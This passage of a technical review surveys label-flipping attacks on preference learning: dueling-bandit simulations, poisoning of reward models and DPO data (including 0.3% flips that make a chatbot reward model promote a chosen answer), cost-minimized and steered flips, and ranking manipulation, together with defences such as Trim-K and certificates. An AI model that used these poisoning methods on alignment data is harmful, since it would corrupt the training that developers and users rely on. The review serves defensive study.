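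Di and Gu return to numerical rewards and let an adversary change the true reward weights every round and also corrupt what the learner observes. The learner has to randomise in this setting, but their algorithm, CRW-FTRL, avoids dividing by small probabilities. It assigns each option a radius that controls how strongly corruption can affect the reward estimates, and it never lets that radius shrink. With K options and a known C, its regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors.

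For a continuous range of options, the bound becomes d√T + dC. The best earlier bound was √(d³T) + dC, so with 100 features the first term, which bounds the loss from learning, is ten times smaller. To reach the new bound, the learner must replace the range with a fine grid whose size grows exponentially with d. Di and Gu leave open whether a practical algorithm can do as well.

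## The four adversaries compared in simulation

Over a few thousand rounds, the guarantees are too loose to show which attack does the most harm or how much the weights help, so Di and colleagues simulated all four attacks against RCDB and three learners without weights.

### The simulated problem

The simulation uses the same 32 options as the earlier spillover example, and the learner knows each option's five features. For the true weights, Di and colleagues drew five numbers at random between −0.5 and 0.5 and rescaled the resulting vector to length 2. Rewards are exactly linear in the features, and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The options and their features stay the same in every round, so the simulation does not test changing contexts.

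Each run lasts 2,000 rounds, and the adversary may flip 45 labels (2.25%). This budget is √2,000 rounded up, which makes the two terms in RCDB's regret bound, one for learning and one for flips, about equal. Di and colleagues averaged the regret over ten runs.

The rewards vary from run to run. Five random draws of this kind, sorted by size, are on average in the ratio 1:2:3:4:5, so weights in that ratio give a typical case. The best option then has a reward of 1.81 and the worst −1.81. The second-best is 0.24 below the best and wins 44% of their clean comparisons. A learner that picked both options at random would have a regret of about 3.6 per round, or 7,200 over the run.

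Honest mistakes greatly outnumber the flips. If the learner drew pairs evenly, people would choose the worse option in about a quarter of clean comparisons, or roughly 500 times in 2,000 rounds. Another 45 wrong labels scattered among these would matter little, so an attack's effect depends heavily on which labels the adversary flips and when.

### The four learners

All four learners estimate the reward weights by maximum likelihood. They differ in how they choose pairs and in whether they weight the labels.

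- MaxInP, short for "Maximum Informative Pair", keeps a set of options that could still be the best and compares the two whose reward difference is most uncertain.
- CoLSTIM first picks the option with the highest estimated reward, then picks its toughest competitor, with a bonus for uncertainty. As Oh describes the method, it also adds random noise to the estimates before making the first pick.
- MaxPairUCB picks the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus an uncertainty bonus.
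- RCDB chooses pairs by the same rule as MaxPairUCB but gives less weight to labels from poorly covered comparisons.

Comparing RCDB with MaxPairUCB is therefore the cleanest test of the weights, but it doesn't isolate how much they reduce the influence of flipped labels, because they also affect exploration. A preference label with a low weight reduces the learner's uncertainty only slightly, so RCDB keeps a large exploration bonus for longer. Di and colleagues also tuned MaxPairUCB's parameters, so the two learners may have used different multipliers for the bonus.

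### Results for each attack

Di and colleagues present the results as regret curves, without a table of final values, so the comparison here ranks regret without giving exact differences.

| Attack | When the 45 flips run out | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Round 45 | RCDB has the lowest regret, and CoLSTIM is its strongest rival |
| Random | Around round 45/p | RCDB has the lowest regret, and CoLSTIM is its strongest rival |
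| Targeted | After about 45 to 90 comparisons of different options | Regret is much higher, but RCDB holds up well |
| Misleading | Depends on how often the learner picks the promoted option | CoLSTIM is the most deceived, and RCDB holds up well |

The greedy attack ends after 2% of the run, so most of its curve shows how well each learner recovers. The random attack is harder to interpret because Di and colleagues don't report the flip probability p. With p = 0.5, the flips would end around round 90, and with p = 0.05, around round 900.

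Targeted flips did much more damage because they left the learner with only wrong labels at the start. In the typical case above, one targeted flip on the two best options does as much damage as about eight uninformed flips. On the best and worst options, the two kinds of flip do almost equal damage.

The misleading attack may last much longer than the other informed attack. If the learner drew pairs evenly, the promoted option would appear in only one pair in 16. If that option also lost 70% of its clean comparisons, the adversary would need about 1,000 rounds to use its 45 flips, leaving the learner only half the run to recover. If the learner soon abandons the promoted option, the adversary may never use all 45, so the four attacks can make different numbers of flips even though they have the same budget.

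CoLSTIM's results show why it matters to test more than one attack. Among the three learners without weights, it did best against greedy and random flips but was the most vulnerable to misleading ones, which an attacker could use to promote a product. Someone who tested only the uninformed attacks, greedy and random, would therefore have chosen CoLSTIM from these three.

Di and colleagues don't explain this weakness, but CoLSTIM's selection rule may be the cause. Once the promoted option has the highest estimated reward, CoLSTIM tends to put it in every pair, so the adversary can flip another label in almost every round. MaxInP chooses pairs by uncertainty, so a high estimated reward doesn't by itself make an option appear in more comparisons.

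### Tuning and prior knowledge

Di and colleagues tuned the three rival learners separately for each attack. A real operator couldn't do this without knowing which attack to expect, so the tuning favoured the rivals. RCDB used one rule for every attack and still did better, which strengthens the case for it.

RCDB had an advantage because Di and colleagues set its weights using the true number of flips. They didn't simulate a wrong budget, so the results don't show how RCDB performs when the budget is set too low and the guarantee no longer helps. The comparison also lacks an unweighted learner that uses the budget to widen its confidence radius, so it is hard to tell how much of RCDB's better performance comes from the weights and how much from having the budget.

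The simulations also did not include a run without flips. A learner has some regret even with honest labels, and learners that explore more have more of it. With a clean run, readers could subtract this baseline regret and compare the damage from each attack. They could also see how much regret RCDB's caution adds when nobody attacks.

Regret also doesn't show which part of the ranking is wrong. In the typical case above, a learner that always shows the second-best option on both sides has a regret of 0.48 per round, and so does one that always shows the best option beside the third-best. Both finish with a regret of about 965, although the first has the wrong winner and the second may have the right one. Di and colleagues don't report how often each learner chose the promoted option, which would measure the misleading adversary's success directly.

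### From 20 to 200 greedy flips

In a second experiment, Di and colleagues varied the greedy attack's budget from 20 to 200 flips in steps of 20, or from 1% to 10% of the labels. Regret grew roughly in proportion to the number of flips and was notably lower for RCDB than for the other learners.

Di and colleagues point out that this agrees with their regret bound, in which the term for flips is proportional to C, but it is only a weak test of the bound. Greedy flips on a single pair mislead a learner for about 2C comparisons whether or not it uses weights, so counting those comparisons also gives roughly linear growth. Even with 200 flips, they would take up only a fifth of the run.

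The timing of greedy flips also helps RCDB, because the flipped labels come first and count for much less than the clean labels that follow. With the settings from the paper's main theorem and a budget of 45, the first label gets a weight of 0.21 if the two options differ in one feature and 0.09 if they differ in all five. After 400 comparisons that test the same single feature, the weight for a pair that differs only in that feature rises to about 0.70.

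An adversary that waited would flip labels that have higher weights, but by then the learner would have more clean evidence to offset them. None of the four adversaries deliberately waits, so the simulations don't show which effect is stronger.

The problem is also easy in several respects. The learner has only five parameters to estimate, and comparing any two options gives it information about at least one of them. Di and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that rewards are linear in known features. We have no short list of features that fully determines what people like in a language model's answers, and a learner with the wrong features would make errors even on clean labels. The simulation doesn't show whether the weights would still help in that case.

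### The same attacks with a risk-averse learner

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* adapts all four attacks to a different problem. The learner chooses one of nine controllers, each with its own probabilities of leading to four possible outcomes. Rewards have two features, and the learner tries to maximise the average reward over the worst 20% of outcomes. Each round, a person compares the outcome with a fixed reference. The adversary may flip 20 of 6,000 labels, or 0.33%, about a seventh of the share in the earlier experiment.

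This experiment includes the comparison that Di and colleagues left out, between a weighted learner and an unweighted one that also knows the flip budget. The weighted learner's advantage was smaller, but still large, when the learners had to estimate how likely each outcome was under each controller:

| Outcome probabilities | Weighted learner, average final regret | Unweighted learner, average final regret |
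|---|---|---|
| Known | 2,603 to 2,700 | 5,367 to 5,505 |
| Estimated | 3,559 to 3,630 | 5,943 to 6,026 |

Each range covers the four attacks. Weighting therefore helps even against a competing method that is given the budget, though an unweighted method with a less conservative allowance for flips might come closer to the weighted method's performance.

The type of attack made almost no difference to either learner, whereas Di and colleagues found that targeted flips did much more damage than greedy or random ones. The smaller share of flips here probably explains part of this discrepancy. The learners also used the full confidence radii from the theory, without tuning, so they explored heavily under every attack. The reported comparison leaves out the third learner, which ignores the possibility of flips and would be the most likely to show a difference between the four attacks.

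The fixed reference also changes the misleading attack. In a dueling bandit, the learner can pair the promoted option with one rival after another, and each forced win counts against a different rival. Here every comparison is with the same reference, so the adversary can't make the promoted outcome beat the others directly.

A further test varied the number of targeted flips. With no flips, all three learners had the same regret. At every budget above zero, the weighted learner had lower regret than the unweighted one with the wider radius in all ten paired trials. The confidence region of the learner that ignored flips became unreliable sooner when that learner also had to estimate the outcome probabilities. The region was correct throughout the run in eight of ten trials with 40 flips, and in none with 60 flips (only 1% of the labels) or more.

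Together, the two papers test greedy and targeted flips at a range of budgets, but random and misleading flips at only one budget each. Saha and Gaillard's test of random flips and Lyu and colleagues' attack on RUCB partly fill that gap, but neither included RCDB.

### Flips combined with delays

Oh's simulations compared the same four learners with Oh's delay-tolerant learner, again with 2,000 rounds and ten runs. Each experiment used one flip budget, and none compared the greedy, random, targeted and misleading rules, so they provide no evidence about which attack is worst.

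Early flips are especially harmful in this setup because a flipped label reaches the learner immediately, while an unflipped label arrives about 100 rounds late on average. If an adversary used 25 flips in the first 25 rounds, almost all the labels available to the learner would be flipped for roughly the first hundred rounds. Oh's learner kept its advantage over RCDB with 10, 15 and 20 flips.

Oh also used features from real datasets, including telescope readings, satellite images and emails labelled as spam or non-spam. In each round, the learner chose from 30 randomly selected items, and an item's class determined its reward. Oh's learner again had lower regret than RCDB and the others, even though a linear function could only approximate the reward. This test is somewhat more realistic than one with artificial features, but the preferences were still simulated rather than collected from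 people. A class label is also much less ambiguous than a judgement about which of two chatbot answers is better.

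## Flipped labels in fixed datasets

Many developers collect all their comparisons before training on them. The learner fits all the labels at once, so a flip has the same effect wherever it sits in the dataset. If the dataset is in random order, the greedy attack is the same as flipping C labels at random. The learner also doesn't choose which pairs people compare, so it can't drop a good option too early, as an online learner can, but it also can't request more comparisons to correct a mistake.

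An attacker benefits from waiting until the dataset is finished, because it may then be able to read all the data and flip only the labels that matter most. An online adversary has to decide on each flip before it knows which pairs will follow.

### Reward models and direct preference optimization

RLHF uses the comparisons in two stages. First, the developer trains a neural network, the reward model, to score answers, usually by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, normally the language model as it was before this training.

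Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It defines the reward of an answer as

β log(π/π_ref)

where π is the probability that the language model gives the answer, π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A further term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. Training adjusts the language model until these rewards fit the labels. A flip therefore affects the language model directly in DPO, while in RLHF it has to pass through the reward model first.

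### Promoting or demoting one outcome

Wu and colleagues did an early systematic study of flipped labels in reward-model data. Their attacker picks an outcome, such as a chatbot answer or a product, and wants the trained reward model to score it above as many others as possible (promotion) or below as many as possible (demotion). Promotion has the same aim as the online misleading attack, but the attacker may also flip pairs that don't include the promoted outcome, since a neural network gives similar outcomes similar scores. The success rate is the share of other outcomes that the model scores below the promoted outcome or above the demoted one.

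They compared two ways of choosing which labels to flip. The gradient-based method estimates how changing each label would affect the trained model, using the same inverse-matrix formula that approximates the effect of a single flip. It flips the labels with the largest predicted effect. The matrix has a row for every weight in the model, so the method is impractical for a large language model. The distance-based method avoids this calculation. It promotes an outcome by flipping pairs in which a similar outcome lost, and demotes one by flipping pairs in which a similar outcome won.

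In most tests, the attacker chose the hardest targets, promoting the outcome that the clean model scored lowest or demoting the one it scored highest.

| Data and model | Labels flipped | Success of the best promotion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness of chatbot answers, LLaMA-7B | 0.3% | 100% |
| Amazon product reviews, neural network | 1% | 60% to 70% |
| Amazon product reviews, neural network | 5% | 100% |
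| Amazon product reviews, linear model | 10% | 100% |
| Simulated robot (Hopper) | 5% | Over 60% |
| Simulated robot (Hopper) | 10% | About 90% |
| Simulated robots (Reacher and Walker) | 10% | Just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | Nearly 50% |

The chatbot result is the most extreme, but it comes from a single run, while the others average five. In a dataset of 30,000 comparisons, 0.3% is about 90 labels. Wu and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the dataset's limited set of prompts and answers. Many comparisons include the target answer or one almost identical to it, and flipping those labels is very efficient. The result shows how vulnerable a repetitive dataset can be, and the robot and Atari results show that the same share of flips would achieve much less elsewhere.

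Demotion was somewhat easier for the simulated robots. In Hopper it succeeded almost every time with 1% of the labels.

The attack also remained effective after the second stage of RLHF. Flipping 1% of the labels raised the frequency of a randomly chosen answer from less than 1% in the clean language model to 93%, and flipping 5% raised it to 99%.

The gradient-based method did better on the simulated robots as the budget grew, and on the linear model of Amazon reviews, but the distance-based method was clearly better on the neural network for the same reviews. A developer who tests a dataset with only one of these methods could badly underestimate the risk.

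The attacker doesn't need complete information. In the robot tests, attacks designed without knowledge of the network's architecture worked about as well as those designed with it. Attacks became less successful fairly slowly as the share of the data the attacker could see and change shrank. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons barely fell in most tests, so a developer who checks only overall accuracy might not notice the attack.

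### Defences that look for bad labels

Wu and colleagues tried four defences from earlier work on classification and regression:

- Spectral outlier removal discards comparisons whose features look anomalous.
- Meta-Sift searches for a clean subset of the data and trains on that.
- Loss-based removal trains a model, discards the comparisons that it fits worst and trains again. It discards 1.5 times as many comparisons as the attacker flipped, so it has to know the flip budget.
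- ALIBI combines differential privacy, which adds random noise to the labels, with a statistical correction for that noise.

ALIBI was the most useful. With 10% of the Amazon labels flipped, it cut the success of promotion from 100% to about 60% and of demotion to about 40%. It also helped in Hopper and Walker but not in Reacher. The two outlier methods had little effect on the Amazon and robot data. On the chatbot data, none of the three defences that Wu and colleagues could run made a significant difference, even though the attacker had flipped only 0.3% of the labels. (Meta-Sift would have taken too long.)

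The repetition in the chatbot data probably explains this failure too. If an attacker reverses many comparisons of nearly identical answers, the false labels agree with one another. The model then fits them well, and an unflipped label among them can look wrong.

Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers spread the labeling over many more people, so that each can corrupt less of the data. The chatbot comparisons came from a larger dataset of about 330,000 question-answer pairs labeled by only 70 annotators, so four malicious annotators could corrupt nearly 6% of it. Wu and colleagues also suggest asking several people about every pair and taking the majority vote.

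A majority vote helps more when the comparison is clear. Suppose four of the 70 annotators always vote for the worse option. If the better option wins 95% of honest comparisons, these four lower its share of wins by 5.4 percentage points when one randomly assigned person labels each pair, and by only 2.1 points when three people vote. If it wins 70%, they lower its share by 4.0 points with one label and 5.2 points with three. When one of the three voters is malicious, the two honest voters often disagree on close pairs and the malicious one decides the result, so close pairs need a larger panel.

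### Each flip shifts the DPO gradient by a fixed amount

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) addresses how few flips the best possible attack would need, which can't be determined from the success rates of particular attacks. It does so for log-linear DPO, a simplified version of DPO in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of known features, plus a constant for each prompt.

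Training moves the weights θ until the gradient of the loss is zero. Flipping label i shifts this gradient by ±βφᵢ, just as it shifts the likelihood equation of a linear reward model by ±φᵢ. The shift doesn't depend on θ, so an attacker with the dataset and the features can calculate it before training begins.

An attacker who wants training to end at particular weights θ† can use this to choose which labels to flip. At θ†, the clean loss has gradient g†, which isn't zero because clean training would end elsewhere. The attacker needs a set of flips whose shifts add up to −g†. Training then stops at θ†, or within ε/m of it if the sum is only within a distance ε of −g†, where m measures how sharply the loss curves.

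Yang and colleagues assume that no answer's feature vector is longer than 1, so a feature difference is at most 2 long and a single flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least

(‖g†‖ − ε) / 2β flips

where ‖g†‖ is the length of g†. With β = 0.1 and a g† of length 20, no exact attack can use fewer than 100 flips. The real minimum is usually higher, because reaching this bound would take 100 comparisons with the longest possible feature differences, all pointing the right way.

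A larger dataset raises the bound. The gradient g† is a sum over all the comparisons, so collecting every comparison twice would roughly double both g† and the bound. The share of labels that the attacker must flip would stay about the same.

Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, so Yang and colleagues give two approximate methods. BAL-A treats the search as finding a nearby point in a lattice and is practical only for small datasets. BMP-A repeatedly picks the flip that best matches the direction of the remaining gap and is much faster. On 50 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit posts, both methods found the same seven flips. BAL-A took 0.69 seconds and BMP-A took about 0.0001 seconds.

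With the flipped labels in this test, the model ended up about 19 times as far from the clean result as from the attacker's target. But Yang and colleagues had built the target by choosing seven flips and adding up their shifts, so they knew a solution existed. The test shows that the methods can recover a hidden set of flips, but it doesn't measure how often attackers could reach a goal of their own.

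### Certificates against small attacks

The same geometry can show that an attack is impossible. Yang and colleagues give two certificates, each of which guarantees that no set of K or fewer flips can bring the gradient at θ† within ε of zero. An attack fails if either of these holds:

‖g†‖ − ε > √K · ‖V‖

(‖g†‖ − ε)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1))

V is a matrix whose columns are the shifts from each possible flip, and ‖V‖ is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. B is the length of the longest shift. The coherence μ is the largest overlap in direction between any two shifts, from 0 if they are perpendicular to 1 if they are parallel.

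The second certificate accounts for flips that point in different directions and so partly cancel each other or miss the target. If B = 0.2 and μ = 0.1, K = 100 flips can't cancel a gradient longer than 6.6. If μ = 1, the limit rises to 20, the same as in the simple count above.

Both certificates are hard to use on large datasets. The second relies on μ, which depends on the two most similar comparisons, so a single duplicate makes it 1, and the chatbot data of Wu and colleagues contain many duplicates. The first certificate avoids this problem, but if all the shifts have the same length, it can improve on the simple count only when K exceeds the number of comparisons divided by the number of features. For 160,000 comparisons and 384 features, that means more than 416 flips.

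Failing both tests doesn't prove that an attack exists. Passing one protects only against the specified target, so an attacker may still reach a different harmful model or move the model part of the way to the target. The defender also must calculate g† from clean labels, which a developer who suspects tampering may not have.

The shift is constant only in log-linear models. In an ordinary neural network, the shift from a flip changes with the weights, so the sum of the shifts at θ† shows only whether training could stop there, and it may also stop elsewhere. A reward model with linear rewards does have the constant shift, but the final language model is then trained against that reward model in the second stage of RLHF.

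### The same reward model from fewer flips

An attacker who already has a working set of flips may be able to get the same result with fewer. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that labels affect a linear reward model only through the sum of oᵢφᵢ, so two sets of flips that change this sum equally produce the same reward model.

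Suppose the answers in one pair differ by 1 in accuracy only, those in a second pair differ by 1 in brevity only, and those in a third differ by 1 in both. In each pair, the first answer won. Flipping the labels of the first two pairs has the same effect on the estimate as flipping the label of the third alone, so an attacker can flip one label instead of two.

With n features, the replacement has to match the original in n sums, but the attacker can adjust N labels, one for each comparison. When N is much larger than n, there are many ways to do this. If labels could take fractional values, finding the way that changes the labels least would be a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. Kusaka and colleagues solve that version and round the answer to whole labels, so the match is approximate.

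They also derive limits on the cost. Let δ be the list of label changes in the original attack, and let P project it onto the part that the reward model can register. The cheapest equivalent attack changes the labels by a total of at least

‖Pδ‖² / (largest entry of Pδ, ignoring signs)

In simulations, the actual minimum lay between this bound and a simple estimate about three to four times as large. Savings appeared once there were roughly five times as many comparisons as features.

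For language models, Kusaka and colleagues began with RLHFPoison, an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. They then trained three models with DPO on each dataset.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Reduction in flips | Increase in answer length, original attack | Increase in answer length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 8% to 13% | 25% to 44% | 29% to 40% |
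| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 20% to 30% | 55% to 163% | 27% to 127% |

On a third dataset, with only 3,820 comparisons, the models had more features than there were training comparisons, and the method saved nothing.

The method reduced the number of flips more on HH-RLHF, but the attack was also weaker. For the smallest model, Phi-3.5-mini, it removed 30% of the flips, but the increase in length fell from 55% to 27%, so the method may need just as many flips to do the same damage. The results for the other two models are too variable to tell. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reduction in flips was smaller, but most of the effect on length remained.

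The theory also implies that an attacker must flip more labels when a reward model has more features, because there are more sums to match. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that attacking a neural network took only half as many flips as attacking a linear model on the Amazon data, but the proof assumes that the features stay fixed during training. A neural network can learn new features that fit the false labels, and Kusaka and colleagues show that in the worst case the attack then needs far fewer flips.

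### Random and selected flips on the same data

The clearest comparison of random and selected flips comes from *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Yang and colleagues took 160,000 training comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences and flipped 48,000 of the labels, or 30%, in three ways:

- Random flips fall on any comparison with equal probability.
- High-impact flips fall on the comparisons with the longest feature differences, whatever their direction.
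- Steered flips come from BMP-A. Their target is a model as far from the reference as the clean one but in the opposite direction.

They then trained a log-linear model with DPO and measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between this model and the one trained on clean labels, averaged over 5,000 prompts with 100 candidate answers each. KL divergence is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ more.

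The KL divergence was 0.041 for random flips, 0.155 for high-impact flips and 0.289 for steered flips. Flips the attacker chose to serve a goal therefore caused seven times as much divergence as the same number of random flips. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the weights, so the weights probably moved between two and three times as far.

Random flips at this rate move the probability that the better option is labeled as preferred closer to one half but keep it above one half, so a learner that knows the flip rate can undo the effect. Yang and colleagues tested this kind of correction, using a method by Chowdhury and colleagues, and it reduced the divergence under random flips from 0.041 to 0.010.

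The same correction made the selected attacks far worse, raising the divergence from 0.155 to 0.304 for high-impact flips and from 0.289 to 1.079 for steered flips. To restore the original margins, the correction multiplies every label's influence by 1/(1 − 2p), which is 2.5 when the flip rate p is 0.3. Magnifying random flips does little harm because they largely cancel one another, but steered flips all push in a direction that helps the attacker. A developer who treats deliberate flips as ordinary annotation errors could therefore get a worse model than by making no correction.

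A rate of 30% is a severe stress test, and Yang and colleagues don't present it as realistic. It is also much higher than the 0.3% that was enough in the chatbot data, but the attacker there needs only a single answer to score highly, while the attacker at 30% tries to reverse what the model has learned about all answers.

### Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K

Yang and colleagues also propose two defences that, like the weights in RCDB, work without identifying which labels are false. Each comparison gets an impact score equal to β times the length of its feature difference, which is exactly how far a flip would shift its gradient. Flipping a label doesn't change the score, so an attacker who changes only labels can't disguise it.

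Trim-K Robust-DPO removes the K comparisons with the highest scores before training. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives the comparison ranked r a weight of

exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)

for ranks up to K, and full weight after that. A small τ makes the method behave like Trim-K and a large one makes it behave like ordinary DPO. With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the values in the main experiment, the highest-ranked comparison gets a weight of 0.09 and the one ranked 24,000 gets 0.30.

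Let N be the number of comparisons, S the sum of the K highest scores and s the highest score that remains after trimming. Yang and colleagues prove that, for any set of up to K flips, Trim-K's average gradient differs from that of clean DPO by at most

(Ks + S)/N + Ks/(N − K)

The first term limits the bias from discarding clean data, and the second limits the damage from flips that survive. If the loss curves enough in the region where training happens, this also limits how far the final weights can move.

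The formula doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing, because Trim-K's limit is never lower than ordinary DPO's. In ordinary DPO, K flips can move the average gradient by at most S/N, and the first term of Trim-K's limit already includes that amount. Trim-K's actual bias may be much smaller than the formula allows if training on the discarded comparisons would have had much the same effect as training on the rest. Whether trimming helps therefore depends on the data and the attack.

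The experiments show how much the effect of flipped labels depends on the attack. The table gives the KL divergence from a model trained with DPO on clean labels after 48,000 flips. Three rows include a penalty for moving the weights far from those of the reference model.

| Training method | Random flips | High-impact flips | Steered flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
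| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K almost eliminates the damage from high-impact flips, because it removes exactly the comparisons that this attacker flipped. Against steered flips, it does worse than no defence. Only 42% of those flips are among the 48,000 highest-scoring comparisons, so Trim-K discards more clean comparisons than flipped ones. About a quarter of the remaining labels are false.

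Long feature differences also carry the most information about the weights. Unlike RCDB, Trim-K ignores how well other comparisons cover the same direction.

Against steered flips, the penalty alone cuts the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming lowers it by only another 9%. That further gain comes from the impact scores, since removing the same number of comparisons at random gave a higher divergence in all ten trials. But WDPO, an existing method for coping with shifts in the data, did better than either version of trimming, with a divergence of 0.103.

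None of the three attacks deliberately avoids the comparisons that Trim-K removes. An attacker who knew K could calculate the same scores and flip only the comparisons just below the cutoff. The guarantee covers such an attack, but no experiment measures how much damage it would do.

### The cost on clean data

If no attack comes, a developer who prepared for one still loses the data that the defence discards. When Yang and colleagues trained on clean labels with defences set for 48,000 flips, the results diverged from ordinary DPO by 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. Both are well below the 0.041 that random flips cause at the same rate.

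The penalty alone produces a larger divergence on clean data, 0.069, so a developer who adds it as a precaution moves the model further from clean DPO than 48,000 random flips would. This measure shows that the model's choices are different, but not whether its answers are worse.

The cost matters most when attacks are small. Yang and colleagues repeated the steered attack on smaller samples of 6,000 comparisons from three datasets, with a KL measure based on two answers per prompt. The figures for Stanford Human Preferences show the pattern:

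| Labels flipped | DPO | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| 10% | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| 20% | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.038 |
| 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.039 |

At 5%, the penalty did more harm than good on all three datasets. At 10%, the harm and benefit were roughly equal on this dataset, and at 20% and above the penalty clearly helped on all three.

The developer also has to choose K. The guarantee holds only if K is at least the real number of flips, but with a fixed 20% attack on the same samples, raising K generally made Trim-K without the penalty worse. With the penalty, the divergence stayed below that of ordinary DPO for every K that Yang and colleagues tried, from zero to 32% of the data. They could pick the best K by comparing each result with a model trained on clean labels, which a developer who needs the defence would not have.

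These experiments train a small set of weights on top of features from a fixed language model. A preliminary test replaced the linear weights with a small neural network. With 30% steered flips, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. Recalculating the impact scores during training lowered the last figure to 0.106. The pattern is the same as in the linear model, but training a full language model also changes the features, which the proofs don't cover.

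Neither defence has been tested against attacks that promote a single answer, which needed the fewest flips of all. The distance-based attack selects comparisons because they resemble the promoted answer, and their feature differences can be long or short. If K were set to match a 0.3% attack, Trim-K would remove about 90 of the 30,000 comparisons in the chatbot data, but there is no reason to expect those to be the ones the attacker flipped.

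## Effects on full rankings and leaderboards

Someone who publishes a ranking needs the whole order to be right, not just first place. Regret is an incomplete measure of a corrupted ranking because it depends only on the options the learner shows. Once a learner has stopped selecting its worst options, their order hardly affects regret. It also has few comparisons between those options, so a few flipped labels can leave them permanently in the wrong order.

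### Measuring errors in a ranking

Three measures describe a ranking more directly:

- Whether the top option is right.
- The rank of a chosen option, which shows whether a misleading attack has succeeded.
- Kendall's tau distance, which is the number of pairs of options in the wrong order. With n options it runs from 0 to n(n − 1)/2.

Suppose four options A, B, C and D have true rewards of 2.5, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2, and the learner always shows its top option on both sides.

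| Learned ranking | Top option right? | Rank of D | Tau distance | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Yes | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C, D | No | 4 | 1 | 2.0 |
| A, B, D, C | Yes | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A, D, B, C | Yes | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D, A, B, C | No | 1 | 3 | 4.6 |

Swapping A with B and swapping C with D each give a tau distance of 1. Over 1,000 rounds, the first swap causes a regret of 2,000 and the second causes none. An adversary could even raise D from last place to second, which may be all a seller wants, without causing any regret.

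Tau distance has the opposite weakness, because it counts an error at the bottom as heavily as one at the top. Many papers convert it into a correlation, 1 − 2 × (tau distance)/(number of pairs), which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Either single swap gives a correlation of 0.67.

### Editing a finished set of comparisons

Rank aggregation combines many comparisons, usually from many people, into one ranked list. In *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022) attacked two standard aggregation methods.

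HodgeRank treats each comparison as a win by a margin of 1 and uses least squares to find the scores whose differences best fit those margins. If A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons, the fitted gap is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, and flipping one of A's wins halves it to 0.2. When every pair is compared equally often, HodgeRank gives the same order as counting each item's wins.

In RankCentrality, the spectral method, a token moves from item to item. The more often an item has lost to another, the more likely the token is to move from it to that other item. An item's score is the share of time the token spends on it in the long run. With only A and B and the same 7–3 record, the token spends 70% of its time on A. With more items, beating a strong one raises an item's score more, because the token visits strong items often. The scores are the leading eigenvector of a matrix, hence the name "spectral".

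The adversary wants a particular ranking, usually the original one with a chosen item moved to the top. It rearranges the existing scores to match that ranking, then finds numbers of wins and losses that would produce those scores. For HodgeRank, it picks the numbers closest to the original data. It may add, delete and flip comparisons without limit. Ma and colleagues prove that HodgeRank will give the chosen scores if the adversary has all the data and a suitable set of comparisons exists.

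The attack was tested on two real datasets. In one, 94 volunteers judged which of two people in photographs was older. The other consists of pairwise comparisons derived from 64,081 ballots cast in County Meath, Ireland, in 2002. The table shows the results for an adversary with full information.

| Data | Method attacked | Chosen item came first | Correlation with the chosen list |
|---|---|---|---|
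| Ages: 30 photographs, 8,017 comparisons | HodgeRank | 5 of 5 tests | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| Ages: 30 photographs, 8,017 comparisons | RankCentrality | 5 of 5 tests | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| Election: 14 candidates, 652,817 comparisons | HodgeRank | 4 of 4 tests | 1.00 |
| Election: 14 candidates, 652,817 comparisons | RankCentrality | 4 of 4 tests | 1.00 |

In the HodgeRank tests on ages, the chosen photograph reached first place, but about 140 to 180 of the 435 pairs were not in the order the adversary wanted. Rounding may be part of the reason, because the adversary has to round its ideal numbers to whole comparisons, and the age data have only about nine comparisons for each possible result, compared with thousands in the election data.

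The RankCentrality rows show the more successful of two versions of the attack. The other version failed in every election test. The attack was also weaker when the adversary knew the order of the photographs but not their scores, succeeding in four of five tests against HodgeRank and three of five against RankCentrality. Ireland does not count votes by either method, so the actual election result was never at risk.

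In simulated data, the original and altered comparison counts had a correlation of 0.999, and Ma and colleagues describe the manipulation as minor. But the correlation doesn't measure how many comparisons the adversary changed. Doubling every count, for example, would leave it at exactly 1. The experiments set no flip budget, so they show what an adversary with access to the database could do but not how many comparisons it would need to change.

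The attack is closest in aim to the misleading attack because it promotes one item, but it is also meant to control the order of all the others.

### Acting on a stream of comparisons

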